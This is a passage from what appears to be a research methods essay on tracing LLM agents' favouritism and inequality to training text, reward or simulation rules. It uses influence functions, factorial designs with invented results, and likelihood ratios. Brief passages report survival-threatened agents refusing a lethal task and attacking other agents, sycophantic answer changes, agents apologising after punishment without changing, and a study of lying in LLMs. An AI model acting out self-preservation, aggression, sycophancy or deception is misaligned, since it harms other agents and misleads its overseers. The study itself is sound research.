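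Such a model could also test whether textbook game theory explains Li and Shirado's finding that language models become more selfish when they reason step by step. If it does, a model trained only on text up to 1913, before those textbooks existed, should not become more selfish when it reasons. If the model did become more selfish, the textbooks would not be needed to explain the finding.

Luo and colleagues tested their model's general knowledge, its grasp of everyday situations and its ignorance of later events, but not how it treats groups or divides money. The model answered 43% of an easy set of science questions correctly, compared with 77% for a smaller modern model. This suggests that social tests would be difficult, since a weak model may split money evenly because it has misread the rules.

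It is also hard to keep modern text and ideas out of the training data. Luo and colleagues report that an earlier model with a cutoff of 1930 could name the American president of 1936. Library stamps and modern catalogue notes get into scanned books, and ordinary post-training brings in modern language and attitudes. Luo and colleagues therefore built the answers in their instruction data from words in the old documents, although a modern model, Claude Opus, wrote the questions for the core set.

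Comparing a 1913 model with a modern one would also mix up too many causes, since their corpora differ in size, subject and quality as well as date. It would be better to compare two models trained on equal amounts of old text, for example one trained on parliamentary speeches and party newspapers and the other on scientific papers and manuals. There may not be enough surviving text to do this at a useful scale.

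Researchers could also use old text to test for idealised values. Many writers before 1913 praised empire and inherited rank. Researchers could give the model facts those writers lacked, let it reason at length, and see whether it stops endorsing such favouritism. To judge the result, they would need to know what people endorse after similar reflection, and they should record this before running the model. Even then, a model that tends to agree with users might change its answer only because the new facts hint at what the researcher wants. Researchers could check for this by also giving it equally long arguments for the opposite conclusion.

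### Tracing an output to its documents

Researchers who can't afford to retrain a model can try to estimate which documents produced a given output. For an open corpus, the simplest method is to search for passages that match the output word for word. A more ambitious one estimates how the output's probability would change if a document had counted for slightly more in training:

influence of d on y ≈ ∇log p(y)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇log p(d)

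Here ∇log p(d) is the change in the parameters that would make document d more probable, ∇log p(y) is the change that would make output y more probable, and H describes the curvature of the training loss. The influence is large when the two changes point in similar directions.

This design keeps the model and its output fixed and varies only the document being scored. If an agent's decision to cut off the other group is inherited from human text, documents about feuds and boycotts should score higher than random ones. If the decision comes from later reward training, possibly no pretraining document will stand out.

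A clear match is informative, but the lack of one means little, because Resnik's argument about compression implies that a bias can come from millions of passages that each contribute almost nothing. The formula is also an approximation around the finished model, and high-scoring documents may share only vocabulary with the output. The natural follow-up is to remove the high-scoring documents and retrain, at least on a small model, as in the edited-corpus experiment.

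### Keeping the rules and changing the agents

To find out what the environment's rules produce by themselves, researchers can run different kinds of agents with the same map, starting wealth, permitted actions and run length. Random agents show the outcome when agents have no preferences. Agents trained from scratch for reward, with no text, add the effect of an objective. Language-model agents add the effects of whatever they learned from text, as well as of their prompts and mistakes.

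*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) compares language models with rule-based agents that play the same game from the same starting resources. The rule-based agents follow explicit settings for how much to produce and how readily to attack. Because researchers know every setting, they can say which simple tendencies would produce a given outcome.

A rule-based town with ten adjustable settings could probably match a language-model town's Gini coefficient, whatever caused the inequality. Researchers should therefore fix the settings before the comparison, or at least fit them in one environment and test them in another. Even then, a match on one aggregate measure is weak evidence that the two towns work the same way. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) reports that groups of language-model agents can cooperate about as much as groups of people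 do, although the agents don't behave like people individually.

Experiments with agents trained without text can also show that a seemingly human pattern doesn't require human text. Anagnou and Salge describe an experiment in which pricing algorithms that learned only from profit kept prices above the competitive level and punished rivals that undercut them. If language models had done the same, people might have attributed the behavior to text about cartels in their training data. The algorithms also settled on different prices across 1,000 runs with identical settings, so even a pattern that looks arbitrary and historical doesn't have to come from human history.

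### Unfamiliar games and real costs

Changing the names in a famous experiment is not enough to hide it from a model. In another experiment that Anagnou and Salge discuss, GPT-4o agents in a version of the El Farol problem behaved the same when the prompt said "Bar" instead of "El Farol Bar", but the model could still have recognised the problem from its structure. Barrie and Törnberg think that only a truly new game, or control over the training text, would settle such cases.

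A good test would keep an old game's wording but change its payoffs so that the remembered answer becomes a bad one. Chen's scripted histories, in which an agent's own group favours outsiders, work on the same principle. Bin Tareaf's benchmark does the opposite, keeping the rules the same but changing how they are presented. An agent that responds to incentives should change its behaviour when the payoffs change but not when only the presentation does, while an agent that recites remembered answers will tend to do the reverse.

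Agents make more mistakes in new games, and random mistakes can look like generosity or indifference. Researchers should first ask the agents to calculate a few payoffs and exclude any agents that can't. They should wait until play has finished to ask the agents what the game resembles, because asking earlier could prompt the model to draw on published studies of similar games.

Costs matter for a related reason. In Chen's costless task, the prompt stated that agents would receive nothing either way. Deleting that sentence cut the share of all-or-nothing splits from more than half to a quarter, although the payoffs were the same. Agents seem to have taken the sentence as an invitation to act out their group membership.

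Researchers could give some real value to points that agents can keep by letting agents spend them on something they need to finish a task, or by training agents on their final balance. Training on the balance adds an objective, which has to be part of the design.

Another option is to threaten the agents' survival. Anagnou and Salge describe a simulation in which agents were told in the prompt that they would die if their energy ran out. When a task required crossing a lethal zone, compliance fell to 33% in GPT-4o and several other models. Under extreme scarcity, some models attacked other agents more than 80% of the time. The threat clearly affected behaviour, but a text predictor may avoid death because people in its training text do. A threat that appears to be part of the simulation's rules can therefore still trigger behaviour learned from that text.

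Anagnou and Salge suggest running each experiment twice, once with explicit payoffs and once with an open question, such as which option the agent recommends. Without payoffs, the choice has to reflect a preference the model already has. They cite work in which language models chose between descriptions of products, papers and films, and preferred those written by language models more often than human raters did. This could be a kind of group favouritism or a preference for a familiar style. Swapping the author labels without changing the text would help to distinguish the two.

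### Crossing text, objective and rules

Each of these designs changes one thing at a time, so it could miss effects that depend on a combination of sources. A factorial experiment tests every combination. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) reports a small one that combines rich or scarce resources with altruistic or selfish agents. Both factors are simulation settings that don't change what the model learned.

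An experiment on the sources of favouritism could cross three factors with two levels each:

- **Text.** Researchers pretrain models on an ordinary corpus, or on an edited one in which people treat outsiders fairly.
- **Objective.** Later training rewards agents for their own balance, or for the whole town's.
- **Rules.** Agents see only each other's group labels, or can also look up how each individual has behaved.

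Everything else would be the same, including the town's size, starting wealth and first few days of scripted history. The results in the table are invented. Each number is how many more points, out of ten, agents give to their own group than to the other.

| Text | Rewarded for | Individual records visible | Group labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited | The town's balance | 0 | 1 |
| Edited | Their own balance | 0 | 1 |
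| Ordinary | The town's balance | 1 | 2 |
| Ordinary | Their own balance | 1 | 6 |

Ordinary text gives an average of 2.5 and edited text 0.5, so the average effect of the text is 2 points. But ordinary text adds 1 point in three of the four settings and 5 in the fourth.

This is an interaction effect. When agents see only labels, the reward for their own balance adds 4 points with ordinary text and nothing with edited text:

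(6 − 2) − (1 − 1) = 4

When individual records are visible, the same calculation gives 0. In this invented town, the habit of siding with one's own group comes from the text. Selfish reward strengthens the habit where it helps, and good information about individuals makes it useless.

No fixed percentage of the 6 points comes from the text, because the effect of editing it depends on the other conditions. Starting from the most tribal town, editing the text alone removes 5 points, changing the reward alone removes 4, and showing the records alone removes 5. These add up to 14, more than the 6 points there were to remove. Starting from the fairest town, reversing each change separately adds only 1, 0 and 1. A researcher who tested rewards only on models with edited text would wrongly conclude that rewards don't matter.

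Researchers could also calculate a Gini coefficient for wealth in the same towns, with random agents under each set of rules as a baseline. The pattern might be quite different from that for favouritism. For instance, the rules might have a large effect on wealth and the text almost none.

Running many towns can't make up for having too few models. If σₘ is the typical variation between models pretrained on the same corpus and σₜ the variation between towns run on the same model, the standard error of the text effect in one setting is

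√[2(σₘ²/m + σₜ²/(mk))]

with m models per corpus and k towns per model. Say σₘ is 1 point and σₜ is 2. One model per corpus with 100 towns each gives a standard error of 1.44 points, too large to detect most of the differences in the table. Four models per corpus with 25 towns each gives 0.76, for the same number of towns. At the cost Tice and colleagues reported, those eight pretraining runs would take about 160,000 hours on H100 chips. A sensible first version would use much smaller models, although small models may not be capable enough to show the behaviour at all.

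### How much a result should count

An observation supports one explanation over another only if it is more probable under the first. The likelihood ratio measures by how much:

likelihood ratio = P(result | explanation A) / P(result | explanation B)

The new odds between the explanations are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. The probabilities in the next two cases are invented.

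Suppose a town of agents trades for a long time under rules like those of the yard-sale model and ends with a Gini coefficient of 0.8. The chance of such a result might be 95% if the agents had inherited greed, and 90% if they had no greed and only the rules concentrated wealth. The ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so someone who thought inherited greed had a 25% chance of being the explanation should now put it at 26%.

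Suppose researchers remove a quarter, a half and then all of the partisan text from a corpus, and favouritism falls steadily with each removal. If models inherit favouritism from the text, this steady decline might have a 60% chance, and not a higher one, because Hu and colleagues' tweet experiment suggests that the decline could also be uneven. If the text had no influence, the chance might be 5%. The first chance is 12 times the second, so the same person's probability for inheritance would rise from 25% (odds of 3 to 1 against) to 80% (4 to 1 in favour).

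The opposite result would be weaker evidence. If favouritism did not fall in step with the amount of partisan text, the ratio would be 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42, and the probability of inheritance would drop from 25% to about 12%. Inheritance would still be possible because a model might learn the bias from a few remaining documents. The case against inheritance would be considerably stronger if favouritism stayed the same even after researchers had removed all the partisan text they could find.

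Ratios from separate experiments can be multiplied only if the experiments' errors are independent. A thousand simulated towns run on one model don't meet this condition, because they share the model's corpus and quirks. Neither do experiments from two laboratories that use the same faulty filter to find partisan text.

If a model recognises an experiment, the result is weaker evidence because it is likely under every explanation. A model that has learned that people approve of an even split may split evenly whether it was trained to be fair, has no use for money or is repeating a textbook. An agent's own account of its motives has a similar weakness. Anagnou and Salge warn that agents may apologise after a punishment and then carry on as before, so researchers should score what agents do rather than what they say.

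Researchers could reasonably call a pattern inherited if changing the text changes the behaviour in several separately pretrained models, and if they also run a text-free baseline under the same rules. They should also have written down beforehand what each explanation predicts. To attribute a pattern to the objective or the rules, they would need to meet the same standard but change that factor instead of the text.

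The table applies to one pattern in one kind of town. The sources can interact, so a result that rules out a source there may not rule it out for another pattern or another kind of town.

| Explanation | What would count for it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited content | Favouritism or hoarding rises and falls with the relevant text, in several pretrained models, while everything else stays the same | Equally capable models trained without that text behave the same way |
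| Effect of the objective | The same base model takes up the behaviour when it raises the score and drops it when it doesn't, whichever corpus it learned from | The behaviour stays the same when the reward changes, even after enough training to change other habits |
| Effect of the interaction rules | Random or rule-based agents produce the pattern just as strongly, and changing the rules changes it in every population | The pattern survives a change of rules, or appears only in language-model agents |
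| Conformity to observed behaviour | Agents follow whichever scripted history they see, including one that favours the other group | Towns with opposite histories behave alike from the first decision onwards |
| Idealised values | With better information and time to reason, agents give up favouritism that their corpus praises, and reach the conclusions that informed people endorse | Reflection leaves the favouritism in place, or the conclusion depends on how the researcher words the question |
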